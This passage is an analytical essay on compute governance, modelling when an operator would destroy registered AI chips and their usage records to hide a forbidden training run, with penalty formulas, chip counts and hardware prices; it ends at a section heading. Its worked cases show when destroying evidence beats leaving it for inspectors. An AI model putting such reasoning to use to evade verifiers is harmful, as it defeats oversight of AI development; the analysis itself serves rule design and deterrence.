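# The economics of destroying AI chips to hide an unauthorized training run

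## Usage records on AI chips, and why an operator might destroy them

A usage record is tamper-evident data, kept on an AI chip or sent from it, that shows what work the chip has done. Some proposals for enforcing rules on the training of large AI models depend on such records. Inspectors would read them from a random sample of chips to find out whether the owner had carried out a forbidden training run. But the owner has physical possession of the chips, and an owner who broke the rules could destroy or discard the ones that hold the evidence and report them lost. Whether this would be worthwhile depends on the value of the chips, the value of the forbidden run, the chance that the violation is discovered anyway, and the penalty if it is.

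### Large training runs and the rules on them

Developers train an AI model by passing data through a neural network and adjusting the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, over a very large number of small steps. This work is almost entirely arithmetic, so the size of a training run is measured by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The largest runs have grown more than fourfold a year over the last decade, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

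The processors that do this work are called accelerators, or AI chips, and the most common kind is the data-center GPU. As an illustrative base case, suppose a training run takes 10²⁶ FLOP and each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. A single chip would need about 7,900 years. To finish in 90 days, the developer needs 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 90 × 86,400), or about 32,000 chips. Suppose also that these chips come from a fleet of 100,000, where a fleet means all the chips registered to one owner. That is a realistic order of magnitude, since O'Gara and colleagues give more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips as an example of what a leading developer uses.

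The chips also need very fast connections to each other. A large network does not fit in the memory of one chip, so developers split the weights into shards, put one on each chip, and have the chips exchange results at every step. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) puts the bandwidth between H100 chips at 900 gigabytes a second, against 64 for a high-end gaming card. Training on slower hardware may be possible, but it would take substantially more time and money. A large run therefore ties up many specialized chips for weeks or months, which makes it practical to regulate.

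Rules on training can cap the size of a run, require approval before it starts, or require the developer to report it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to assess and mitigate risks and report incidents. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP until a later order revoked it in January 2025. Advance approval exists mainly in proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight earlier publications on international AI agreements and finds it in four of them.

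These rules depend on what developers choose to disclose. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the European, American and British arrangements and found that none has an independent technical way to check reported compute or to confirm that developers have disclosed every relevant run. A hidden run is one that breaks such a rule and that the operator conceals from the verifier. The operator is the company or state that owns or runs the chips, and the verifier is the regulator or international body that inspects them.

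### Shavit's scheme

Shavit's paper proposes a way to close that gap. It assumes the operator is a "covert adversary", who may gain from breaking a rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. The design has four parts, each depending on the one before.

The first is on the chip. At random moments its firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware, briefly pauses the work and copies the shard of weights then in memory to storage that the operator keeps. It also computes a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that, for practical purposes, only that exact data could produce. This hash is the usage record. It either stays on the chip, in memory that only the firmware can write to, or goes to a server that the verifier trusts. Destroying the chip erases a hash stored on it, but not one already sent to the server. In Shavit's worked figures, each chip takes a snapshot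 once every ten days on average.

An inspector can learn nothing about a training run from a hash alone, so the operator must also keep a training transcript for every model. The transcript holds the training data in order, the settings, and a series of intermediate copies of the weights. When an inspector finds a hash, the operator has to produce the transcript that leads to it. The verifier then re-runs a few segments, on a computing cluster that both sides trust, to check that the transcript is genuine. If it is, the verifier can work out the run's size, its training data and the resulting model's capabilities. Small runs need transcripts too, since an inspector cannot tell from a shard alone whether it came from a small run or a large one. Transcript checking is the least finished part of the design, and Shavit leaves a provably secure method as an open research problem.

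The third part is a registry that lists every chip and its owner. Without it, an operator could train on chips that the verifier did not know about. Shavit thinks a registry is feasible because so few factories can make these chips. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could produce chips at the 14-nanometer scale or finer. Each chip would enter the registry when it reached its final owner, and the entry would need updating whenever the chip changed owners or was damaged.

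In the last step, the verifier inspects chips drawn at random from the registry, either by sending an inspector or by having the chips shipped to a neutral site. The inspector confirms the serial number, which also shows that the operator still has the chip, then reads the record and looks for signs of tampering. Shavit insists on physical inspection because remote reporting alone may not be secure against a well-resourced operator with unlimited access to its own hardware.

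### Why every chip used is evidence

The inspector needs to find only one of the chips that took part in a hidden run. A shard contains millions or billions of values, and the chance that a different run would produce the same ones is negligible. A single hash therefore commits the operator to one transcript, which covers the whole run, including the work of chips that nobody inspected.

A verifier therefore needs to inspect only a small sample of chips. Shavit calculates that for an owner of 100,000 chips, about 60 inspections a year would give a 90 percent chance of catching a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, even if the owner spread it over a full year on about 4,000 chips. The run is easier to catch in the base case, where it lasts 90 days and uses 32 percent of the fleet. Ten random draws would then include at least one of its chips about 98 percent of the time.

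This holds only if the chips carry a record, and nearly all would. At one snapshot every ten days, a chip would average nine over a 90-day run and have about a one in 8,000 chance of having none. If the rule limits the size of a run, a snapshot from before the run passed the limit doesn't prove a violation, because the operator might have stopped there, so Shavit promises detection only for runs of at least twice the limit. But if the base-case run passed the limit halfway through, about 99 percent of the chips would still hold at least one incriminating snapshot.

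The evidence is spread across about 32,000 chips, so an operator who relies on destruction has to destroy nearly all of them. Suppose the operator destroyed half and the verifier ignored the loss. The remaining fleet of 84,000 chips would still include 16,000 from the run, and ten draws would find at least one of them about 88 percent of the time.

### What the scheme provides for missing chips

The scheme includes countermeasures against other kinds of evasion. If an operator refuses inspection, Shavit treats the refusal as an indication of guilt, as in a financial audit. Tampering with a chip tends to leave physical damage, which inspectors look for. A false transcript has to pass tests that the operator does not know in advance.

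Destroying chips can look like an accident, because chips also fail or get lost in transit or in fires. A missing chip is a registered chip that the operator cannot present with a readable record, whatever the reason, and its absence doesn't show whether the cause was an accident or a cover-up. That ambiguity is worth paying for if the operator wants to keep looking compliant. For illustration, if the operator loses $25,000 per chip and gains $2 billion from the hidden run, destroying all 32,000 chips would cost $800 million and leave it $1.2 billion ahead, assuming no other consequences.

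Shavit's scheme covers the consequences of destroying chips in a single footnote. Under footnote 22, in the "rare scenario" that a large number of one owner's chips are lost or destroyed beyond recognition, the verifier or an international consortium can investigate whether the owner is lying to evade oversight. The footnote does not specify how many chips count as a large number or who carries the burden of proof. It also sets no penalty for the loss itself or for an investigation that ends without a finding, a likely enough outcome when the main physical evidence no longer exists.

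The same paper has a stricter rule for unfinished chips. If they disappear on the way from the factory to the plants that cut and package them, Shavit holds whoever had them last responsible for the violation, regardless of motive. Shavit proposes no equivalent rule for finished chips, although only a finished chip could hold proof of a hidden run. The omission is understandable, because Shavit presents the design as a set of open problems and did not set out to solve mass destruction.

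The verifier would also notice large-scale destruction very quickly. The registry would still list the destroyed chips, so in the base case about a third of the verifier's draws would land on a chip that the operator could not produce. But the verifier would lack proof of a hidden run, so the operator would escape punishment under a rule that punishes only proven runs.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that a verifier check the location and owner of randomly sampled chips from manufacture through to end-of-life destruction. These checks are meant to stop anyone from assembling an undeclared cluster out of chips that are no longer tracked. Preserving the evidence on the chips is a separate aim that requires rules on how and when an operator may dispose of them.

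### The position in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no known law or international agreement requires AI chips to keep usage records, and the technology needed to meet such a requirement is not ready. Ansari rates on-chip metering, a related mechanism that counts the FLOP a chip performs, as technically plausible but without working prototypes. The H100 contains counters that track its operations, but engineers designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined adversary. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide enough deployment. On that basis, work begun at the end of 2026 would reach wide enough deployment between about 2032 and 2034. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also expected most verification methods to need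 years of research first, but noted that inspectors could start visiting data centers and counting chips immediately.

Proposals still assume that the gap will close. Four of the eight publications compared in *How to Catch a GPU* include on-chip verification. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes an agreement under which inspectors would confirm that declared chips run only existing models and are not used for large-scale training.

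Actual policy has focused on where chips are. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, which had not yet passed (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). The version Huizenga (2026) proposed in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would let the department keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and would exempt chips inside the United States. That record would be part of a registry, but it would not include what a chip has computed.

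On 30 November, Nvidia announced that cloud providers outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips must install its Fleet Intelligence tool, to combat smuggling and diversion (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool sends operating data from servers to a service that Nvidia runs, so some infrastructure for off-chip records already exists. But the tool is designed to confirm the identity and location of chips, and *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (TecnoAndroid, 2026) points out that knowing where an accelerator is does not establish who is using its computing power. A Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November covers remote use of chips in third countries, but press accounts describe it as governing who may access the chips and mention no duty to keep records on them.

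There is also no documented case of an operator destroying chips to hide a training run, which is unsurprising when there are no records to destroy. In the nearest case, US prosecutors have charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro with diverting restricted Nvidia hardware to China. TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War* reports the allegation that they staged dummy servers for inspectors while the real ones were on their way abroad. If the allegation is true, people with a great deal of money at stake have already tried to deceive inspectors making a physical count of AI hardware, though their method, unlike destruction, preserved the chips' value.

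## The operator's choice: comply, leave the records, or destroy them

An operator considering a hidden run can comply with the rule, carry out the run and leave the records on the chips, or carry out the run and then destroy the chips that hold the records. A penalty prevents the run only if each of the two unlawful options costs the operator at least as much as the run is worth. In the base case, a $3 billion penalty makes the run unprofitable for an operator that leaves the records, but an operator that destroys the chips still makes a net gain of $600 million.

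### Leaving the records

The standard economic model of law enforcement comes from a 1968 essay by the economist Gary Becker, reprinted as Becker (1974), *Crime and Punishment*. Becker assumes that people break a rule when they expect to do better that way than by using their time and resources for something else. An offender gains an income Y, faces a probability p of conviction, and on conviction bears a punishment worth f. The offender's expected utility is

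p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U converts money into utility. In the first term the offender pays f out of Y, so a convicted offender keeps the proceeds and pays the punishment on top. If the offender is risk-neutral, meaning that only the average outcome matters to it, the expression reduces to Y − pf, and the offense pays only if Y is larger than pf.

For a hidden run, let B be the gain, which is what the run is worth to the operator beyond its best lawful alternative. Let q be the chance that the verifier proves the run when the records are in place, and P the penalty that follows. Complying is then worth zero by definition, and running while leaving the records is worth B − qP. The penalty deters this course when

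qP ≥ B.

Most of q comes from random sampling. If n of the C chips in a fleet hold a record of the run and the verifier draws s of them, the chance of drawing at least one is

1 − (C − n choose s) ÷ (C choose s)

where "choose" counts the possible samples of s chips. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *REPLAYAUDIT*, use the same formula for a related problem, in which an auditor re-runs sampled steps of a fine-tuning job that a client has outsourced. Ten samples from 200 steps have only a 5 percent chance of including a single false step, and a 41 percent chance of including at least one of ten. A hidden run is much easier to hit, at 98 percent for ten draws in the base case, because its chips are a large share of the fleet. The base case sets q slightly lower, at 0.95, because the verifier still has to prove the violation after finding a record. That figure implies that the later steps succeed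 about 97 percent of the time.

### Adding the option of destruction

An operator that destroys the chips loses n times v in hardware value, where v is the value lost per chip. The rules may also impose a fixed charge of m for each missing chip. A verifier may still prove the run from other evidence, with probability r, in which case the operator faces a total penalty of K. The expected cost of destroying the chips is n(v + m) + rK, so the run is worth B − n(v + m) − rK to the operator.

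An operator that breaks the rule will choose whichever unlawful course costs less, and it will break the rule only if that cost is below B. Deterrence therefore requires that

the smaller of qP and n(v + m) + rK ≥ B.

The legal scholar Chris Sanchirico gives a general version of this result in *Detection Avoidance* (2006). He defines the effective sanction as the lowest total of expected punishment and concealment spending that an offender can achieve. That total can never exceed the expected punishment for an offender who hides nothing, since hiding nothing is always possible. For chips, K and m can therefore raise the effective sanction to at most qP. If qP is below B, the operator will carry out the run and leave the records, and no rule against destruction will deter it.

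In the model, the operator destroys either all of the chips used or none of them, which is a reasonable simplification. Suppose the operator instead destroyed half of them, at a cost of $400 million, and the verifier drew ten chips from those that remained. With a penalty of $3 billion, the expected penalty would still be about $2.56 billion. The total would be about $2.96 billion, which is more than it would cost to leave all the records or to destroy them all.

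Two other assumptions matter more: that the operator is risk-neutral, and that it keeps the gain even when the verifier proves the run took place. The second follows Becker's formula, and the result changes considerably without it.

### The base case

All the inputs here are illustrative. As before, destroying the chips costs $800 million (nv) and the gain is $2 billion. The cost depends on chip prices and on how the operator spread the run across its fleet, and the gain is harder to estimate. The verifier proves the run with probability 0.95 if the records are intact and 0.2 if the chips are gone. The penalty is $3 billion in both cases, and there is no missing-chip charge.

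If the operator leaves the records, it faces a 95% chance of a $3 billion penalty, for an expected cost of $2.85 billion. This is $850 million more than the run is worth. Destroying the chips costs $800 million in hardware but lowers the chance of the penalty to 20%, for a total expected cost of $1.4 billion. That is $600 million less than the run is worth, so the operator goes ahead with the run and destroys the evidence.

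The two courses cost the same when qP equals nv + rP, so the penalty at which the operator switches is

P = nv ÷ (q − r) = $0.8 billion ÷ 0.75, or about $1.07 billion.

Destroying the hardware is the cheaper choice only above that figure, where the protection gained is worth more to the operator than the hardware.

| Penalty (P = K) | Expected cost of leaving the records | Expected cost of destroying the chips | Cheaper course |
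|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | $0.48 billion | $0.90 billion | Leave |
| $1.07 billion | $1.01 billion | $1.01 billion | Equal |
| $2 billion | $1.90 billion | $1.20 billion | Destroy |
| $3 billion | $2.85 billion | $1.40 billion | Destroy |
| $4 billion | $3.80 billion | $1.60 billion | Destroy |

At all five penalties in the table, the cheaper course costs less than the $2 billion the run is worth, so the operator carries out the run. A rule-maker who considered only the option of leaving the records would conclude that a penalty of about $2.11 billion was enough to deter the run, because 0.95 times that figure is $2 billion. At that penalty, an operator willing to destroy the chips would still make about $780 million.

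Each additional dollar of penalty adds 95 cents to the operator's expected cost below the switching point of $1.07 billion, but only 20 cents above it. Raising the penalty from $1 billion to $1.1 billion would increase the operator's expected cost by about $70 million, and it would cut the verifier's chance of proving the run from 95 percent to 20 percent.

The operator's attitude to risk could change these results. Becker shows that a risk-averse offender responds more to a change in the size of a punishment than to an equal percentage change in its probability, and that the reverse holds for an offender who likes risk. In the base case, an operator that destroys its chips has an 80 percent chance of finishing $1.2 billion ahead and a 20 percent chance of finishing $1.8 billion behind. A company that could not survive the loss might choose not to destroy its chips even though the average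 outcome is favorable, while one that expected to fail without the new model might accept worse odds.

### Why higher penalties encourage concealment

For risk-neutral offenders, only the product of the probability of being caught (p) and the punishment (f) matters. Becker concludes that the state can save money on police and courts by catching fewer offenders and punishing them more heavily. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, finds that the highest possible fine is not always best once one counts what offenders spend to avoid being caught.

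Malik's objection applies to chips mainly when the penalty is high enough to make the operator destroy them but too low to deter the run. An operator that faces a $500 million penalty carries out the run and keeps its hardware. At $3 billion it still carries out the run, but it also destroys $800 million worth of working accelerators and most of the evidence. The higher penalty leaves the verifier worse off, along with everyone who could have used the chips. If the penalty is high enough to deter the run, nobody has a reason to destroy anything, and the objection has little force. Becker's reason for accepting a low chance of detection is also weak here, because ten inspections find a base-case run almost every time and cutting them would save very little.

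Sanchirico generalizes Malik's insight as the "detection avoidance principle," which holds that a sanction discourages an offense but also gives those who still commit it more reason to hide it. If the fine is $100,000, lowering the chance of being caught by one percentage point is worth $1,000 to the offender, and doubling the fine doubles that value. At a penalty of $3 billion, each percentage point is worth $30 million. Destroying the chips lowers the chance of being caught by 75 points, which is worth $2.25 billion to the operator and costs $800 million in hardware.

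There are corporate examples, though Sanchirico admits that systematic evidence is scarce. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen shredded documents from its work for the energy company Enron after learning of an inquiry by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. According to the government's brief, it also deleted tens of thousands of e-mails and other files, working at three or more times its usual rate. The Supreme Court later overturned Andersen's conviction because the jury instructions were too broad. In antitrust, Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) repeat a claim by others in the field that companies hid their cartels more elaborately as enforcement in Europe and the United States became tougher. The claim doesn't establish how much of the change was due to higher fines.

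Penalties would affect chip destruction differently from document shredding. A company can shred a few more documents each time the fine rises, because the cost of shredding is mainly staff time. Destroying the chips costs $800 million, and destroying only some of them doesn't help. A higher penalty therefore has no effect on concealment until it reaches the switching point, where the operator goes from destroying nothing to destroying everything. A rule-maker who raised penalties gradually would get no warning before the operator destroyed the evidence.

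### Punishing the cover-up

Sanchirico's main argument is that punishing the destruction as well runs into the same problem. A penalty for concealment gives offenders a reason to hide the concealment, and a penalty for hiding it gives them a reason to hide that too. In one of Sanchirico's cases, a court ordered the investment bank Morgan Stanley to hand over e-mails in a fraud suit, and the bank withheld them. The court then ordered the bank to produce documents about the withholding, and it failed to produce 125 of them.

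Raising P and K by the same amount makes destroying the records more attractive relative to leaving them. In one of Sanchirico's examples, some extra effort at concealment lowers the chance of one fine by two percentage points and raises the chance of another by one. Raising both fines from $400,000 to $1 million makes that effort $6,000 more attractive. The same happens in the base case, where P and K are equal. Raising both by $1 billion adds $950 million to the expected cost of leaving the records but only $200 million to the expected cost of destroying them. K would have to rise by $4.75 for every dollar added to P to keep destruction from becoming relatively more attractive.

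Sanchirico concludes that, in theory, each layer of concealment should carry a heavier sanction than the one below it. In practice, courts can hardly tell the layers apart, and American sentencing instead adds less for higher layers. Under the 2005 federal guidelines, a typical first offender would get 18 months for obstructing an investigation, about six more months for obstructing the investigation of that obstruction, and nothing more for further layers. Sanchirico therefore prefers to change evidence-gathering procedures so that concealment achieves less.

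The regress depends on the offender being able to hide the cover-up, which the registry makes difficult for chips. A destroyed chip is still listed there, whereas a shredded document that no outsider knew about leaves no sign that it is gone. Under a missing-chip charge, the operator owes money for any missing chip, whatever the reason, so inventing an explanation would not avoid it. The operator would instead have to make the missing chip look present. The dummy servers in the Supermicro case were allegedly an attempt at something similar, but an inspector who checks serial numbers and reads records is harder to deceive than one who only counts machines.

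The concealment penalty K has no such protection. The verifier can impose it only after proving the run, and a registry that shows 32,000 missing chips doesn't show what they were used for. If K rises, the operator has more reason to support a false account of the loss and suppress other traces of the run, which would lower r. Doubling K from $3 billion to $6 billion would add $600 million to the expected cost of destruction if r stayed at 0.2. If the operator's extra efforts cost little and cut r to 0.1, rK would stay at $600 million and the expected cost would barely rise.

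In *Controlling Avoidance*, Tabbach and Nussim distinguish between regulating avoidance in advance, for example with a tax, and punishing it afterwards. They find that regulation in advance, where feasible, reduces the incentive for avoidance. The missing-chip charge is close to such a tax, because the operator knows before it destroys a chip that it will owe the money. At r = 0.2, a dollar the operator is certain to pay has the same effect as five dollars of K. This comparison assumes the verifier knows how many chips are missing. Ten random draws would show that something was wrong, but the verifier would need a full count to calculate the charge. The charge also falls on operators whose chips really did burn or get lost.

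### Concealment that the rules do not reach

An operator may be able to hide a run in ways that no rule punishes. *(Non)Regulable Avoidance and the Perils of Punishment*, also by Nussim and Tabbach, considers offenders who can avoid punishment in several ways, some of which the state cannot penalize for practical or constitutional reasons. Examples include never creating the evidence and mounting a vigorous legal defense. Deterring one method then does not necessarily reduce total avoidance or the number of offenses, and it can be better not to punish a method even when the state could.

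In the chip model, the operator chooses the cheapest option, and each additional method of hiding the run adds an option. If another method had an expected cost of $1.5 billion, a missing-chip charge could raise the operator's lowest cost from $1.4 billion to at most $1.5 billion. The registry does not help against methods that leave no registered chip missing, such as training on unregistered chips.

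Ordinary disposal is a more immediate problem. Sanchirico notes that American companies can usually destroy documents under a standing retention policy without penalty, as long as they have no specific investigation in mind. Operators will likewise need to retire chips that wear out or become obsolete. If the rules penalized only suspicious losses, an operator could wait until its chips were due for replacement and had little value left, then dispose of them along with their records. In the model, both v and m would then be close to zero. A charge on every chip without a readable record, whatever the reason, removes this option, provided that operators have an approved way to hand over the records before disposal.

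Nussim and Tabbach also argue, in *Deterrence and avoidance* (2009) and *Controlling Avoidance*, that harsher punishment can even increase crime. This cannot happen in the base case, where there is only one run. A higher penalty never lowers the cost of either unlawful course, so it can't make an unprofitable run profitable.

A larger penalty can lead to more violations if the operator can carry out two hidden runs on the same chips. Suppose the second run is worth $400 million and the penalty applies to each run proven. At a penalty of $500 million, the operator does best to carry out only the first run and leave the records, because a second run would add $475 million in expected penalties. At $1.5 billion, it does best to destroy the chips. The second run then adds only $300 million in expected penalties and no further hardware loss, so the operator carries out both runs. This matters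 for any scheme that expects operators to keep the same chips for several years.

Better lawful alternatives avoid the problem, because Nussim and Tabbach find in the same paper that they reduce both crime and avoidance. In the chip model, the gain B is measured against the best lawful alternative, so a better alternative lowers B and makes both unlawful courses less attractive by the same amount. If an approval process let the operator do lawful work worth $600 million more than its present alternative, B would fall to $1.4 billion, and the base-case penalties would be just sufficient.

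### If a caught operator forfeits the gain

So far the operator has kept the benefit of the run even after the verifier proved it. A stricter regime could also take the gain away, for example by requiring the operator to delete the model and surrender what it had earned. The operator then enjoys B only if it escapes detection. If it destroys the chips, and there is no missing-chip charge, the run is worth

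(1 − r)B − nv − rK

and deterrence requires this to be zero or less. With the base-case figures, the chance of keeping the gain is worth 0.8 × $2 billion, or $1.6 billion. After subtracting $800 million for the chips, the expected penalty has to cover the remaining $800 million. Since the operator pays only one time in five, K must reach $4 billion. The base-case penalty of $3 billion is too low even with forfeiture, and the operator would still expect to make $200 million.

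Forfeiture works like an addition to the penalty. K would have to be $6 billion if the operator kept its $2 billion gain even after the violation was proved, $5 billion if the verifier could recover half of the gain, and $4 billion if it could recover all of it. Partial recovery is a realistic possibility, because deleting a model does not remove what the operator's staff learned from building it.

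Forfeiture is almost enough to deter an operator that leaves the records. Its 5 percent chance of keeping the gain is worth $100 million, so a fine of about $105 million would deter it. But a rule-maker who relied on confiscating the model and kept fines low would still give the operator a strong reason to destroy the chips. With no fine, the run would be worth $100 million if the operator left the records and $800 million if it destroyed the chips.

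## What destroying the chips costs

In the base case, destroying the chips costs $800 million, but the number of chips and the value of each can vary widely. Destroying new servers at late-2026 prices would cost more than $1 billion, while destroying six-year-old chips could cost about $240 million. An operator willing to spread the run over a year could cut the cost by three-quarters.

### How many chips a run takes

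A chip that delivers *a* FLOP a second for *T* seconds contributes *aT* FLOP to the run. A run of *H* FLOP therefore needs

n = H ÷ (a × T)

chips. Shavit uses the same expression for the minimum number of chips in a hidden run, and gives the H100 a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Chips in a real training run fall short of their peak, because they spend part of the time waiting for data and for each other. The base case assumes that they reach 40 percent of it, or 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. That percentage is illustrative, like the $25,000 per chip in the table.

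| Size of the run (FLOP) | Chips needed for 90 days | Loss at $25,000 a chip |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 320 | $8 million |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | $80 million |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | $0.8 billion |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 161,000 | $4 billion |

The loss grows in proportion to the size of the run. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the size at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, destroying every chip used would cost only about $80 million. The largest run in the table is too large for the base-case fleet of 100,000 chips and would take about 145 days even if the operator used all of them.

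Shavit assumes that chips run at their full peak. This is the cautious choice for a verifier because it gives the fewest chips to find and the lowest cost of destroying them. At full peak, the 10²⁶ run needs about 12,900 chips, which cost $320 million to destroy. The true figures are probably closer to the base case, but an operator with better engineers needs fewer chips and so has fewer to destroy.

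A slower run also needs fewer chips. The 10²⁶ run takes about 16,000 chips, worth $400 million, if it lasts 180 days, and 7,900 chips, worth $200 million, if it lasts 365 days. But the operator gets its model later, and the verifier has more chances to inspect the chips before the operator destroys them.

### What a chip sells for

CloudZero (2026), which sells software for tracking cloud spending, puts a new H100 at about $31,000 in the last quarter of 2026 and a used one at $25,000 to $35,000. The base-case price of $25,000 is at the bottom of the used range. At $31,000 a chip, destroying the base-case chips would cost about $1 billion.

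That is still not enough to deter the run. Once the chips are gone, the base-case penalty of $3 billion has an expected cost of only $600 million, so the lost hardware would have to be worth $1.4 billion, or about $43,500 a chip, to offset the rest of the gain. Philpot reports in *Used GPUs for AI* that used H100s sold for as much as $50,000 in mid-2024, when they were hardest to get, and that prices then dropped sharply. Under the same rules, a $3 billion penalty could therefore have deterred the run in 2024 but not two years later.

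Newer chips cost more. The H200 is a later version of the H100 with more memory, and the B200 and B300 belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. IntuitionLabs has collected estimates for the H200, the B200 and the GB300 rack, a cabinet that holds 72 Blackwell chips. For the B300, Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026) cites South China Morning Post listings that put an eight-chip server at $770,000 to $1.2 million in the United States.

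| Chip | Price of a single chip | Price of a complete system, per chip | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about $31,000 | $31,000–40,000 | CloudZero |
| H200 | $30,000–55,000 | $40,000–53,000 | IntuitionLabs |
| B200 | $30,000–50,000 | $50,000–63,000 | IntuitionLabs |
| B300 | not given | $96,000–150,000 | Freedom Bunker |
| GB300 rack | not given | $42,000–90,000 | IntuitionLabs |

All of these figures are uncertain. Ferreira (2026) writes in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* that the price in China, up to $3.4 million, is five to six times the American price. That implies a US price of roughly $570,000 to $680,000 per server, well below the other listings. Used prices are even less certain. Laurent (2026) warns in *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* that the published figures are asking prices from particular sales channels and do not establish a market-wide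 discount.

An operator selling 32,000 chips might also get less per chip than the going rate. Compute Exchange (2026), which runs a marketplace for used hardware, says it has received requests for anywhere from hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs. If that is right, buyers exist for the base-case quantity, but the claim comes from the company's own press release. A lower bulk price makes destruction cheaper, since the operator gives up only what it could have sold the chips for.

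### A chip, a board or a whole server

Data-center operators usually buy accelerators in servers of eight, which also contain ordinary processors, memory and network cards. If destroying only the accelerators removed the evidence, the operator would keep the rest of the server. An accident, real or staged, would often destroy the whole server.

At American prices, a new eight-chip server costs about 15 percent more than its H100s. CloudZero gives $285,000 as the typical price of the server, and eight new H100s at $31,000 each cost $248,000. The gap is wider in China. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 complete machine 3.4 million, 5090 hundred units 455,000* lists a single H200 card at 420,000 yuan in September and a complete H200 server at 5.78 million yuan. Eight cards would cost 3.36 million yuan, so the server costs 72 percent more than its cards.

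Part of that gap comes from how the chips connect. Some servers use separate cards that plug into standard slots, while others mount the accelerators on a shared board with faster links between them. Shanghai Metals Market's *5090 Complete Machine 620,000, H200 HGX Up 6%* lists a server with the shared board at 5.66 million yuan, against 4.1 to 4.2 million for one with separate cards, and attributes the premium to the board and the high-speed interconnect. A large training run needs those links, so the higher price is the relevant one.

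If these markups applied to the base case, losing whole servers would raise the value lost per chip from $25,000 to between $29,000 and $43,000, and the total loss to between $920 million and $1.4 billion. At the top of that range, the hardware loss would be almost enough to deter the run at the base-case penalty.

An operator that destroyed only the accelerators would not recover the full value of what remained. A server without them earns nothing until the operator finds replacements that fit. Exit Technologies, a hardware reseller, says buyers don't value an eight-GPU system like a loose pile of cards, because they pay for equipment they can put to work quickly. Even so, a rule-maker should assume the smaller loss, because the operator decides how much hardware to destroy and has good reason to keep as much as it can.

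### Destruction compared with ordinary use

Training does not use up a chip. At an illustrative rent of $2 an hour, using a chip for 90 days costs $4,320. An operator that buys a chip for $25,000 and destroys it after 90 days has paid about six times as much for the same work. If the chip would still have been worth $25,000 at the end of the run, destroying it adds a $25,000 loss to the $4,320, bringing the total to nearly seven times the rent.

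The general measure is the value lost per chip divided by the rent over the run:

v ÷ (hourly rent × 24 × days)

The same ratio can be expressed in time. At $2 an hour, $25,000 would pay for 12,500 hours, or about 521 days, which is 5.8 times the length of a 90-day run.

This ratio depends on the length of the run, not its size. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours however the operator schedules it, so the rent is always about $139 million. A longer run needs fewer chips, so the operator has fewer to destroy. The cost of destroying the chips falls to 2.9 times the rent at 180 days and 1.4 times at 365 days.

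Actual rents have risen and fallen sharply. The H100 first rented for about $4.70 an hour and then for more than $8, before falling to about $2, according to Latent Space's *$2 H100s*. The price of one-year contracts rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). A separate index that combines spot and contract prices, described in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, puts the H100 at $2.82. Customers who rent on demand pay more. The cloud provider Nebius raised its list price for an H100 to $4.50 an hour on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). For the newer B300, The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026) gives an index price of $7.19 in late November.

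| Chip and value lost | Hourly rent | Rent for 90 days | Value lost ÷ rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case, $25,000 | $2.00 | $4,320 | 5.8 |
| H100 in a new server, $35,600 | $2.82 | $6,090 | 5.8 |
| H100 in a refurbished server, $21,000 | $2.82 | $6,090 | 3.4 |
| B300 in a new server, $96,000–150,000 | $7.19 | $15,500 | 6.2–9.7 |

The refurbished price is calculated from CloudZero's estimate that a new H100 server costs about 70 percent more than an equivalent used one. For new hardware, the sixfold figure is reasonably accurate, because chips that cost more also rent for more.

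Rent covers electricity, buildings, staff and the provider's profit as well as the hardware, so the gap is wider when the cost of destroying a chip is compared with depreciation alone. CloudRift's *The True Cost of GPU Ownership* calculates that an eight-chip H100 system loses $5.48 of its value per hour, or about $1,480 per chip over 90 days. Destroying a $25,000 chip costs about 17 times that.

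At these ratios, nobody would destroy chips in the ordinary course of business, but destruction is not necessarily too expensive for a hidden run. The base-case operator spends the equivalent of $139 million on computing and expects to gain $2 billion. It could pay another six times that amount and still come out ahead. The ratio matters more for a run whose value is close to its computing cost, since almost any loss of hardware would wipe out the profit.

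### Scarcity, delay and lost revenue

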